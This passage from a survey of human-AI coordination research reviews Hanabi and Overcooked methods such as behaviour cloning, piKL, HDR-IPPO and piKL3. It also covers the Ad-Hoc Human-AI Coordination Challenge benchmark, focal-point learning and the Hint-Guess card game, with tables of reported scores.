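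Cloning can also use symmetry. Both Hanabi teams randomly permuted the colours in the recorded games. This gives the clone more varied examples and stops it from treating red as special, but the clone can still learn that people discard their oldest card.

### Training a partner for the clone

A clone copies people, but a good partner may need to do something different, such as fetching a plate while the other player fetches onions. Carroll and colleagues therefore put a clone in the game as a fixed partner and used reinforcement learning to train a best response, the policy that scores highest with that partner. They had about 16 recorded games per kitchen. They trained this clone on half of them and a separate clone for testing on the other half.

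They then paired each of 60 people with a best-response agent, a self-play agent or an agent trained in a population of other agents. Each person played with the same agent in five kitchens. The best-response agent scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better of its rivals in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in tests with the second clone. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the other agents' habits, which a clone cannot do.

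In one ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in one fixed direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. When carrying onions, the best-response agent tended to adapt to the person's route.

A best response may learn to exploit flaws in the clone. Suppose a Hanabi clone happens to play its newest card after two identical hints in a row because no recorded game contained that sequence. A best response could learn to repeat a hint as a signal to play that card, which would confuse a person.

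Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, suspected this kind of overfitting when a best response scored an average of 23.19 with a clone that averaged 19.72 with itself. The higher score alone doesn't prove overfitting, since a stronger partner would also raise the average.

### Following people unless another move is much better

Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, uses the clone as an anchor. The agent estimates the future reward Q(τ, a) of each action and chooses the action with probability

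P(a) ∝ π_human(a | τ) × exp(Q(τ, a)/λ)

where π_human is the clone and λ sets how closely the agent follows it. With a very large λ the agent plays like the clone, and with λ close to zero it simply maximises its estimated reward. This formula gives the best trade-off between the average of Q and a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the agent's probabilities are from the clone's.

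Suppose Bob has to discard either his oldest or his newest card. In his position, people discard the oldest 90% of the time, and λ is 2:

| Expected gain from discarding the newest card instead | Probability that Bob discards the oldest |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 90% |
| 1 point | 85% |
| 4.4 points | 50% |
| 10 points | 6% |

If the two discards are equally good, Bob follows the human habit. If discarding the oldest card would probably lose the game, the difference in Q outweighs the habit. In cooperative games, agents usually do better by always taking the most probable action. Bob would then discard the oldest card unless discarding the newest was better by more than λ log 9, or about 4.4 points.

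Unlike a symmetry-equivariant policy, an agent using piKL can break a tie between equivalent options the way people do, provided the clone has learned which option people choose.

To estimate Q in Hanabi, the agent samples hands that it might be holding, tries each legal move, and simulates the rest of the game with the clone playing both sides. Jacob and colleagues used about 10,000 simulations per move. The scores below are for two agents that both used the method:

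| Setting | Human moves predicted correctly | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone (λ = 0) | 25.3% | 20.23 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 |
| λ = 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 |
| λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 |
| Clone alone | 63.6% | 8.81 |

At λ = 2, the agents lost about one percentage point of accuracy but scored almost 13 points higher. At λ = 10, they predicted people's moves at least as well as the clone and still averaged a score of 15.23. Jacob and colleagues looked through the games and found that the agents avoided many of the clone's blunders while using the same human-like signals.

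Search alone predicted far fewer human moves, even though it also assumed a human-like partner. One likely reason is that several moves often have almost the same value, so the choice between them depends on small errors in the estimates.

### Adding the penalty during training

Searching before every move is slow. Dizdarević and colleagues instead applied a similar penalty during training, in a method called human-data-regularised IPPO (HDR-IPPO). It starts from a copy of the clone and continues with self-play, minimising

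(1 − λ) × L_IPPO + λ × KL(π_clone ‖ π)

where L_IPPO is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. The clone itself stays fixed. At λ = 0 only the reward matters, and at λ = 1 only agreement with the clone does. They used values between 0.1 and 0.3.

HDR-IPPO's penalty is a KL divergence in the opposite direction from piKL's. Suppose people split evenly between two moves. Under piKL, always choosing one of them gives a penalty of λ log 2, which a small gain in reward can outweigh. Under HDR-IPPO, the penalty grows without limit as the probability of either move approaches zero, so the agent has to keep using both. Jacob and colleagues had not found the exact form of the penalty critical in their own work.

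The extra training made the agents much less likely to score zero. The two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of their games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. After HDR-IPPO, no agent scored zero in more than 0.4% of its games. The two-player agents' accuracy at predicting human moves fell by only three and eight percentage points.

Starting from human play was not enough without the penalty. When Dizdarević and colleagues set λ to 0, the agents' scores soon collapsed and then recovered slowly. In three-player games with two agents trained by HDR-IPPO, the original clone averaged 18.92, while the agent trained without the penalty averaged 6.93. That agent had not finished learning, and other training settings might have worked better, but it had evidently lost much of the clone's ability to follow human conventions.

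### The three steps of piKL3

Hu and colleagues combined these ideas in an agent for two-player Hanabi, called piKL3:

1. **Model people of different skill levels.** They generated 250,000 games with piKL, drawing each player's λ from around 1, 2, 5 or 10, and trained a new network to imitate them. A low λ gives stronger play and a high λ stays closer to the original clone. Copies of the new model averaged between 21.81 and 22.66.
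2. **Train a human-like best response.** The agent learned to play with this model, but chose the action with the highest Q + λ log π_human, with λ = 0.1. A move that people make a tenth as often as another therefore had to be worth at least 0.23 points more. This is a weak preference that mostly breaks near-ties.
3. **Search during play.** Before each move, the agent ran piKL with λ = 2 and the best response as the anchor, mainly to catch serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

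The first step alone kept 500 graphics processors busy for 42 hours.

### Games with players of mixed skill

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through Reddit, Board Game Arena, social media and Discord groups. Each played one game with piKL3, one with an ordinary best response to the clone, and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The order was random, and the testers did not know which partner was which. The agents even waited longer before difficult moves, to make them harder to recognise. These are the average scores, with standard errors:

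| Testers' own rating | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginner (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Expert (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |

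Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents outperformed the human experts. The overall evidence is modest, since piKL3's lead of 2.6 points is small compared with the standard errors. The results by skill level are more informative. With the 42 non-expert testers, both agents averaged about five points more than the human experts did, but with the expert testers, the human experts did better than either agent.

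Experts and casual players use different conventions, which could explain this. Experts know a few published systems and can quickly recognise which one a partner is using, but a beginner may not understand their hints. Both agents learned from games on Board Game Arena, where relatively few experts play, so they saw many more examples of how casual players respond. An agent trained on expert games might well show the opposite pattern.

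The experiment showed no clear difference between piKL3 and the ordinary best response. The best response played well with beginners and intermediate players, even if it had learned to exploit flaws in the clone.

### Repeated games with experts

Hu and colleagues expected piKL3's advantage to be clearer with strong partners, so they asked experts to play up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point.

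| | Ordinary best response | piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% ± 4.0% | 31.9% ± 4.4% |

The differences are in the expected direction but are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games). Each expert also played several games, so the results are not fully independent.

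Hu and colleagues did not have the budget to test the three steps separately, so it is unclear which of them helped. They also did not test an agent trained without human data. The experiments therefore show that agents trained on human games can be good partners for people, but not how much of their success depends on the human data.

### How much human data is enough?

Twenty observations were enough in the traffic game, while piKL3 began with about 240,000 recorded games. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how the amount of data matters in simulated driving. They trained a policy to imitate human drivers from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, then trained new policies by self-play with a KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding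 or leaving the road.

They tested the policies on unseen scenes in which every other road user followed a recorded human path:

| Human driving data | Scenes with an at-fault collision | Scenes where the car left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human data brought most of the benefit when combined with about 60 years' worth of simulated driving. An imitation method that used 52 days of human driving had at-fault collisions in 1.6% of scenes. However, cars trained with the human data left the road more often.

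The recorded road users could not react to the car, so these figures do not show how people would respond to it. The human data also seems to have changed the car's pace more than its choice between equally good conventions. Cars trained without human data rushed to their destinations in 38 time steps on average. Those trained with it took 64, kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions.

Small datasets have been less useful in Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues released 3,079 games, but agents trained on the two-player games scored lower with human proxies than agents trained with off-belief learning, which uses no human data. A clone trained on the released two-player games predicted 46% of people's moves, while clones trained on the full collection of about 100,000 games predicted 67%.

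Some of Hanabi's most informative conventions are rare. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, studied plays that people made immediately after a hint about a different card, as in a finesse. Such plays made up 4% of all plays on hanab.live, or less than one per game. When the hint named a colour, they failed 61 percentage points less often than the hint's literal content would predict. A thousand games would contain several hundred such plays, spread over many positions, so a clone trained on those games would have few examples of each.

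## How can one measure whether an agent does what people expect?

When an agent and a person each choose once from the same list, the simplest measure is the match rate, the probability that they choose the same option. If the agent picks option i with probability aᵢ, and a share hᵢ of people pick it, the match rate is

a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Suppose 80% of people choose one of two options and 20% choose the other. An agent that picks each option half the time matches a person 50% of the time. Two people drawn at random from the group match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which is what the coordination index estimates. An agent that always picks the popular option matches a person 80% of the time. No agent can do better, because the match rate is an average of the two human shares, weighted by how often the agent picks each option, so it cannot exceed the larger share.

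The best partner in this game needs to know what most people choose, but it should not copy the minority. Predicting people and imitating them are therefore different aims, and a measure can reward one at the expense of the other. Cross-entropy, a common measure of prediction, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the agent gave to the option a person actually chose. Lower values are better:

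| Agent's probability of picking the popular option | Match rate | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.50 |
| 99% | 79% | 0.93 |
| 100% | 80% | Infinite |

The exact imitator has the best cross-entropy, and the agent with the best match rate has the worst. Even the agent in the third row has a worse cross-entropy than a coin-tosser, because it assigns a probability of only 1% to something people do 20% of the time.

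The match rate also depends on whose choices are measured. In a group where 30% choose the first option and 70% choose the second, the agent that always picks the first option matches only 30% of the time, while a coin toss would match 50% of the time.

In Hanabi, a good partner usually has to respond to a person's move rather than copy it, so the average score with human partners takes the place of the match rate. Games with people are slow and expensive to arrange, so researchers have developed several cheaper measures.

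### What cross-play leaves out

The easiest measure is cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs of one method play together. Hu and colleagues argued in 2020 that if these agents cannot play together, they are unlikely to play well with people. But good cross-play does not show that agents will play well with people, since the agents can all agree on a convention that no person would recognise.

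The high-entropy Hanabi agents, for example, played well together but poorly with bots trained on human games. Chirra and colleagues found a similar pattern among agents trained with off-belief learning. A level-6 version had a slightly higher cross-play score than an older level-4 version (24.32 against 23.76), but it averaged only 14.92 with the bots, compared with 19.70 for the level-4 version.

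Cross-play also does not measure how the partnership feels to a person. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) developed rating scales for this, using Hanabi games that 94 people played with both human and artificial partners.

### Comparing how agents and people play

A response table shows how an agent reacts to each move its partner can make. Two-player Hanabi has 20 moves: five colour hints, five rank hints, five plays and five discards. Hu and colleagues used such tables to find the private colour codes of self-play agents, counting how often each move followed each of the others in 1,000 games per agent.

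Conventions that depend on the situation are harder to see in a response table, because the table averages over situations. An H-Group player's response to a red hint depends on which cards the hint identifies, so the table would show plays spread across different positions.

Two simpler statistics describe a player's style. Information per played card is the average share of a card's two attributes (colour and rank) that a player knows when playing it. A player who always knows both scores 1, and one who plays only unhinted cards scores 0. Communicativeness is the share of turns on which a player gives a hint when a hint token is available.

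Fukushima and colleagues defined the convention gap as the difference between the failure rate that hints literally imply and the actual failure rate. Fukushima and Puphal compared the gap for people on hanab.live (about 26 percentage points) with the gap for off-belief agents (1.6 percentage points at level 1 and 21.7 at level 5). The gap does not measure skill, since the level-5 agent averaged 24.16 points per game while the people averaged 18.52.

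Breaking the gap down by situation can show which human conventions an agent lacks. The gap was about 40 points for both people and the level-5 agent when players immediately played a card their partner had just hinted by colour. People and the agent differed mainly in plays that followed a hint about another card, as in a finesse. Such plays after a colour hint made up 2.6% of human plays but only 0.3% of the agent's.

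A large gap does not mean that an agent depends on the convention. When Fukushima and Puphal prevented level-5 agents from making the type of play that contributed most to their gap, the score fell by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 when they blocked other plays at random equally often. Blocking the eight types that contributed most together lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the eight separate losses. The agents apparently conveyed the same information in other ways when only one type was blocked.

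An artificial case shows what each measure can detect. Suppose people used a red hint to mean "play your newest card" and a blue hint to mean "discard your oldest", and a training method gave every agent the reverse code:

| Measure | Needs human games? | Would it reveal the reversed code? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-play between agents | No | No, because the agents understand each other |
| Information per played card | Yes, for comparison | No |
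| Communicativeness | Yes, for comparison | No |
| Convention gap | Yes, for comparison | No, because both codes convey equally much |
| Response table | Yes, for comparison | Yes |
| Prediction of human moves | Yes | Yes |
| Score with a human proxy | Yes, to train the proxy | Yes |

A prediction test counts every move equally, while the score depends only on the consequences of the moves. Choosing the "wrong" one of two useless cards to discard therefore matters as much in a prediction test as misreading a hint and losing the game.

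### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues combined the last two measures in a public benchmark, the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, all by players who used H-Group conventions. They released 1,858 of the two-player games and 1,221 of the three-player games, and kept the rest private to encourage methods that need little human data.

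The four human proxies, two for each number of players, are clones trained on the full collection and then improved with HDR-IPPO. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 when playing with copies of themselves, close to the 23.09 that people averaged in the recorded games.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways that the proxies still played like people:

- **Playing with the clones.** The three-player clones lost most games with their own copies, but when two of them joined a proxy, the median score was at least 17.
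- **Predicting moves.** In games held back from training, the two-player proxies' most probable move matched the person's 63% of the time. The person's move was among the proxies' top two 82% of the time and among their top four 95% of the time. The three-player proxies' first choice was right 43–44% of the time.
- **Style.** Information per played card was 0.44 in the two-player human games and 0.43 and 0.44 for the proxies. Communicativeness was 0.47 for people and 0.45 and 0.48 for the proxies.
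- **Reading a game.** In one 66-move game between proxies, 88% of the moves followed H-Group conventions. Many of the mistakes came from confusing one convention with another, as a person might. In others, a proxy failed three times to play a blue 3 after a hint to play it.

The prediction results are the most convincing because they use new human games and would expose a reversed code. Playing well with the clones is weaker evidence, since the proxies started as clones and their training kept them close. Quite different conventions could produce similar style statistics, and one game is too few to establish much. None of these checks involved people playing with the proxies, which Dizdarević and colleagues call the ultimate validation and leave for future work.

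Researchers enter the challenge by registering an experiment in advance, and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games with two players, three players or both. The proxies run on the organisers' server, so entrants cannot train against them. An agent receives only the information a player would have. The games cover all seating orders, and in some three-player games the entrant's agent fills two seats. A team that loses all its lives scores zero. Entrants can then also try to predict people's moves in the private test games, and these predictions are scored by cross-entropy.

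### The scores

Dizdarević and colleagues tested eight baselines. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent to play with a population, here 36 self-play agents saved at four stages of their training. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, chose each move from a written description of the game. The limit on human data does not apply to the last two rows, which are reference points.

| Method | Two players: mean | Median | Cross-entropy | Three players: mean | Median | Cross-entropy |
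|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 | – | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 12 | 29.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 | 11.55 | 6 | 5.97 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 | 12.87 | 18 | 6.40 |
| HDR-IPPO | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 | 14.03 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Self-play (IPPO) | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 0 | 8.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 0 | – | 14.62 | 18 | – |
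| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | – | 14.38 | 18 | – |
| Cloning | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Human proxies with each other | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 | 20.86 | 21 | 0.62 |
| Best response to a clone of the full data | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 | 18.80 | 19 | 7.53 |

With two players, off-belief learning did best without using any human games. The best response came within two points of it using a clone trained on 1,000 games, and nearly equalled the proxies using one trained on the full collection. That last result may be inflated, because the clone and the proxies came from the same games.

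Other-Play's two-player median of 19 is far above its mean of 13.91, most likely because of lost games. If its other games averaged 20 points, it must have scored zero in about 30% of them all. In a typical game, it scored only three points less than off-belief learning, but it was much more likely to score zero. The median doesn't reflect these failures if they happen in fewer than half the games. From the mean alone, Other-Play would seem mediocre in every game.

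These scores measure particular agents and are weaker evidence about the methods in general. The self-play and Fictitious Co-Play results each come from a single training run. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games, and the rules in its published three-player prompt swap the numbers of hint tokens and lives.

### Good predictors and good partners

Cloning had the lowest cross-entropy of the two-player baselines and also the lowest score. The best response to a clone had more than 12 times the cross-entropy of cloning but averaged 17 points more. The best response predicted people's exact move 25% of the time, compared with 46% for cloning.

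As in the example with two options, part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to produce an agent that puts nearly all its probability on one move, which raises cross-entropy sharply whenever a person does something else. The prediction test is also easier for the clone than a real game, because the clone is given the people's real earlier moves at each step, so its errors never build up.

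The two measures do not have to conflict. Off-belief learning had the highest score and, despite training on no human games, a much lower cross-entropy than the best response. But cross-entropy is a poor way to choose between agents meant for play. Dizdarević and colleagues trained three versions each of cloning, the best response and HDR-IPPO, and entered the version of each with the lowest cross-entropy, which may not have been the best partner.

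### Can one community's games stand for people?

All the proxies learned from players who had studied the same conventions, those of the H-Group. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this does not restrict the proxies too much, because the conventions are a collection of techniques that players combine differently depending on their skill. The games vary somewhat, but they are not typical of how people in general play. Players averaged about 23 points, compared with 15.88 in the Board Game Arena games that other researchers used for cloning. The lowest two-player score in the collection is 1, so the collection apparently leaves out games in which a team lost all its lives. If so, the proxies had few chances to learn how people play when a game is going very badly.

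Fukushima and Puphal found that the released two-player games closely resemble their own separate sample from hanab.live. Across types of play, the convention gaps in the two samples correlated at 0.97. This supports using the data as a record of how the hanab.live community plays, but both samples describe what Fukushima and Puphal call taught play. Even for taught play, a proxy for human players may lose some of their conventions. Clones that Fukushima and Puphal trained on human games kept the conventions that people share with off-belief agents but lost the ones specific to people.

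Agents score differently with other proxies. Level-4 off-belief agents averaged 16.76 with Clone Bot, which learned from Board Game Arena games, and 21.04 in the challenge. Other-Play agents averaged 8.55 and 13.91, respectively. The agents rank in the same order in both, which is somewhat reassuring. But Clone Bot is also a weaker player, so the differences do not show how much conventions matter.

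In 2026, Chirra and colleagues compared two stand-ins for the same community. One was the challenge's pair of two-player proxies, and the other was the Will-Hanabi bot, which a member of the Hanabi community wrote and which follows the H-Group's beginner conventions. They also tested policies that the language model Claude Fable 5.1 wrote as code, with and without a description of those conventions. They trained a neural network by self-play, too, and rewarded it for choosing the same moves as code written by GPT-6 Astra, which was given the conventions.

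| Method | Cross-play | With the challenge's proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (IPPO) | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The guided network did best with both partners. Its score of 21.75 is higher than that of any 2025 baseline that used limited human data, although the two sets of results may not be strictly comparable. Chirra and colleagues report that the proxies average 23.80 when paired with themselves, about a point more than in the 2025 results, while off-belief learning scored over a point less with the proxies than it did in those results.

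Off-belief learning scored well with the proxies and very poorly with the Will-Hanabi bot, even though the proxies and the bot are both supposed to play by H-Group conventions. This may be because the proxies were trained on the play of people who sometimes break the conventions, so they can respond sensibly to an unconventional hint, while the bot's fixed rules give every hint its conventional meaning. Telling Claude Fable 5.1 the conventions raised its score with the bot by more than five points but did not improve its score with the proxies. An agent's score with one stand-in may therefore not predict its score with another, even when both represent the same group of players.

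## Can an agent find what stands out without copying people?

People trying to match each other's choices often pick the only option of its kind, the middle of a row or the first item on a list. A program can check for these properties without any record of what people chose. Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster (2000), in *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions*, studied how automated agents that cannot communicate could use such properties to find focal points.

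### Four properties a program can compute

Kraus and Rosenschein had defined four such properties in *The Role of Representation in Interaction*, a paper in Steiner and Müller's workshop pre-proceedings (1991):

- **Uniqueness:** the option is the only one with some attribute.
- **Uniqueness complement:** it is the only one not known to have some attribute.
- **Centrality:** the other options lie symmetrically around it.
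- **Extremeness:** it is at one end of an ordering, such as the tallest or the smallest.

Suppose two robots have lost contact and want to meet at one of five evenly spaced huts along a road. Both have the same information:

| Hut | Colour | Has a well? | Why it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | White | Yes | Extreme: the furthest west |
| B | Red | Yes | Unique: the only red hut |
| C | Grey | Yes | Central: two huts on each side |
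| D | White | Unknown | Uniqueness complement: the only hut not known to have a well |
| E | Grey | Yes | Extreme: the furthest east |

Every hut stands out in some way, so the robots can't choose a meeting place from the four properties alone. Kraus and Rosenschein favour whatever takes the least reasoning to find. Their agent checks single attributes first, then pairs such as "grey and has a well", then triples, and keeps the candidates it found earliest. This rules out far-fetched answers, such as 10 and 90 in Schelling's puzzle about dividing $100 into two piles. It is the only split where the number of tens in each pile is a perfect square and the first pile is smaller, but an equal split is much easier to notice.

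With the huts, however, the agent finds all five candidates in its first step. The robots also need to rank the properties. If both rank uniqueness first, they will meet at the red hut.

The right ranking can depend on the task. In another of Schelling's puzzles, five election candidates receive 19, 28, 15, 29 and 9 votes in a first round, and players win money if they vote for the winner of the second round. The candidates with 29 and 9 votes are both extreme, but people naturally favour the one with the most votes. Kraus and Rosenschein concluded that an agent needs to know which attributes are relevant to the action, and they left that problem for later work.

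In simulations with randomly generated options, Kraus and colleagues found that focal points could help agents coordinate. But two agents that run the same algorithm on the same information will agree, even on an option that no person would choose. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) still uses the properties to classify the choices of people and language models.

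### Learning which properties people use

Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2010), in *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination*, tested a similar set of properties on people. They kept centrality and extremeness, used one property, singularity, for options that are rare or distinctive, and added firstness, which favours the first option in a list or the closest one on a map.

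In focal point learning, a program scores every option on each property. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, then learns from human choices how to use the scores. If there are three options, it receives 12 numbers, four for each option, and nothing else about the game. The agent can therefore learn only general habits from people, such as a preference for rare colours, and not a preference for a particular colour such as red.

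Zuckerman and colleagues collected choices in three games where every match was worth the same. More than 275 people played the first game online, and about 80 students played each of the others. The table shows how much more often focal point learning predicted a person's choice than classifiers trained on a plain description of each game:

| Game | Options | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
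| Pick the pile | Three identical piles of money on a grid of coloured squares | 28 |
| Candidate selection | Five people described by sex, age, height and profession | 22 |
| Shape matching | A row of seven circles, rectangles and triangles | 18 |

The classifiers trained on plain descriptions did only slightly better than random guessing. An agent that chose the option with the highest average score, without learning from anyone, did better than those classifiers but worse than focal point learning. So the properties were useful by themselves, and human data made them more useful by showing how much each one mattered.

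Focal point learning also carried over to new versions of a game. Zuckerman and colleagues replaced the three colours in the pile game with four black-and-white textures and changed the shape of the grid. Without further training, focal point learning still predicted about 62% of choices, against about 45% for the agent that did no learning. Singularity applies to both versions, since a rare texture has high singularity just as a rare colour does. The classifier trained on plain descriptions fell to the chance rate of one in three because it had learned about particular colours.

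A harder version let players meet on any of eight squares, which showed trees, grass, stones or a lake. Focal point learning predicted 34% of choices, compared with 16% for the classifier trained on plain descriptions and 12.5% for random guessing.

Some of what people found prominent depended on who they were:

- **Reading direction:** When 81 students in Israel had to tick the same square in a four-by-four grid, 40 chose the upper left corner and 32 the upper right. Nearly all of Schelling's respondents had ticked a square on the other diagonal. The students wrote from right to left, which may explain the difference.
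- **Familiar names:** In the candidate game, 16% of students chose the second candidate when the candidates had numbers. When they had surnames, and the second was called Cohen, 27% chose that candidate. The other four had common American surnames.
- **Shared training:** In a pilot study with 14 computer science graduate students, many chose piles in the same row or column as the starting square, even when another pile was closer. Several worked in robotics and explained that turning is costly for a robot.

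Even the preference for heads depends partly on wording. When the question was "Heads or Tails?", 23 of 30 people chose heads. When it was "Tails or Heads?", only 13 of 29 did. An agent that always chose heads would match 77% of people in the first case and 45% in the second. People's tendency to pick the first option explains much of this difference, but a program that considered only word order would miss the remaining preference for heads.

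### When a signal resembles its meaning

In these games, both players choose from the same list, but in others one player sends a signal that the other has to interpret. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who shares no language with a shop assistant and waves her red hat to ask for strawberries rather than blueberries. The hat works because its colour is closer to that of strawberries than to that of blueberries, even if it doesn't stand out from her other clothes.

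People can also match things they perceive with different senses. When they are asked to assign the names "bouba" and "kiki" to a curvy shape and a jagged one, they usually call the jagged one "kiki". Researchers have found this in different cultures and in young children.

Matching by similarity does not break the symmetry between colours. If someone swapped red and blue everywhere, the customer would wave a blue hat to ask for blue strawberries, and she would still be matching colours. A symmetry-equivariant agent can therefore follow the same rule.

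However, people do not always use a signal to point to what they want. In *Instantaneous Conventions*, Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) asked people to work towards a common goal using very simple signals and no language. Participants invented conventions that changed from trial to trial as the situation changed, and they could successfully use the same signal to convey opposite messages. In *Invertible signals*, Misyak and colleagues describe similar reversals in a computer game with different virtual scenes.

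Reversing the meaning of a signal can make sense. Suppose Alice can see inside three boxes and has one sticker to put on a box for Bob. Both know how many boxes contain prizes. If there is one prize, she should put the sticker on the box that holds it. If there are two, she should put it on the empty box, which shows Bob where both prizes are, because marking one prize would leave him unsure where the other is. Bob can understand either message by asking what a sensible partner would do with a single sticker.

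### The Hint-Guess game

Ma and colleagues designed a card game called Hint-Guess to test whether trained agents would discover similarity for themselves. Each card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. A hinter and a guesser each hold five cards, and both can see both hands. The game then has three steps:

1. The program chooses one of the guesser's cards as the target and shows only the hinter which one it is.
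2. The hinter shows the guesser one card from the hinter's own hand.
3. The guesser picks a card. Both players earn 1 point if it has the same number and letter as the target.

The program shuffles the cards separately for each player, so the players cannot use a card's position as a code. A guesser who picks at random succeeds about 28% of the time, rather than 20%, because a hand can contain duplicates.

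If the target is 2B and the hinter has a 2B, the obvious hint is 2B. In other cases, the guesser has to consider what the hinter would have shown for a different target. Suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C, the guesser holds 1B and 2A, and the hinter shows 3C. That card has nothing in common with either of the guesser's cards, but the hinter would have shown 1B if that were the target, so the target must be 2A.

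Self-play can also produce arbitrary codes. With nine kinds of card, there are 9! = 362,880 codes that give each kind a different meaning. Little in an ordinary neural network favors "2B means 2B" over the others. Its input describes the cards, but it has only a separate output for each action, and nothing marks a particular output as showing a card with a 2 and a B on it.

Ma and colleagues therefore built a network that also takes the features of an action as input. To evaluate action k, it calculates

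Q_k = F(average of Attention(O₁, …, Oₙ, A_k))

where O₁ to Oₙ describe the cards the agent has to consider, A_k describes the card it might show or pick, and F is an ordinary neural network. Q_k is the expected reward. The attention step compares the descriptions with one another. The agent repeats the calculation for each action and takes the one with the highest value.

A simple calculation shows why this helps. Each card can be described with six digits, three for the number and three for the letter, so 2B is 010 010 and 2C is 010 001. Multiplying two descriptions digit by digit and adding the results gives the number of features the cards share, which is two for two 2Bs, one for 2B and 2C, and zero for 2B and 3C. Attention adjusts the descriptions with learned weights and then computes products of this kind, so the network can easily detect how similar two cards are.

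### Two conventions from one network

Ma and colleagues trained 20 pairs of agents with each method, starting from different random points. These are the average scores:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Attention without action features | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Other-Play | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Attention with action features, all agents | 0.76 | 0.37 |
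| – agents that match like with like | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| – agents that match unlike with unlike | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Off-belief learning was bound to fail here because a hint from a random hinter is as uninformative as the light in the Cat and Dog game.

Other-Play's low score is weaker evidence about the method. Matching like with like would still work after the relabelling and earn far more than 0.35, so the objective allowed a better policy than training found. Ma and colleagues ran Other-Play only with an ordinary network, so the comparison does not show how well it could perform with action features.

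The new network almost eliminated arbitrary codes, but the agents split into two groups. One group showed and picked the most similar cards, while the other showed and picked the least similar. With a target of 2B, agents in the second group would show a card with a different number and letter, even if they had a 2B. This convention is just as systematic, and its users also reason by elimination. In the example with 1B and 3C, they won 92% of the time in cross-play by reversing the two hints.

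Agents from different groups scored close to zero together, much worse than random guessing, because each consistently steered the other away from the target. This explains the low average cross-play score of 0.37 that Ma and colleagues report. If the runs split evenly and mixed pairs never won, the expected score would be (0.77 + 0.71)/4 = 0.37.

The two conventions resemble "repeat" and "switch" in the two-stage lever game. Neither depends on the names of the numbers or letters, so symmetry cannot rule out either. The network makes similarity easy to detect, but its learned weights determine whether similarity makes a card more or less attractive.

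### The test with students

Ma and colleagues asked ten university students to give hints in 15 games each. The students then guessed from one another's hints, and the researchers gave the same 150 hints to trained agents. Nobody learned whether a guess was correct, so the students could not adjust to their partners.

| Guesser | Success with human hints | Same choice as the human guesser |
|---|---|---|
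| Another student | 75% | – |
| Agents that match like with like | 77% | 80.7% |
| Ordinary network | Barely above chance | 40.7% |

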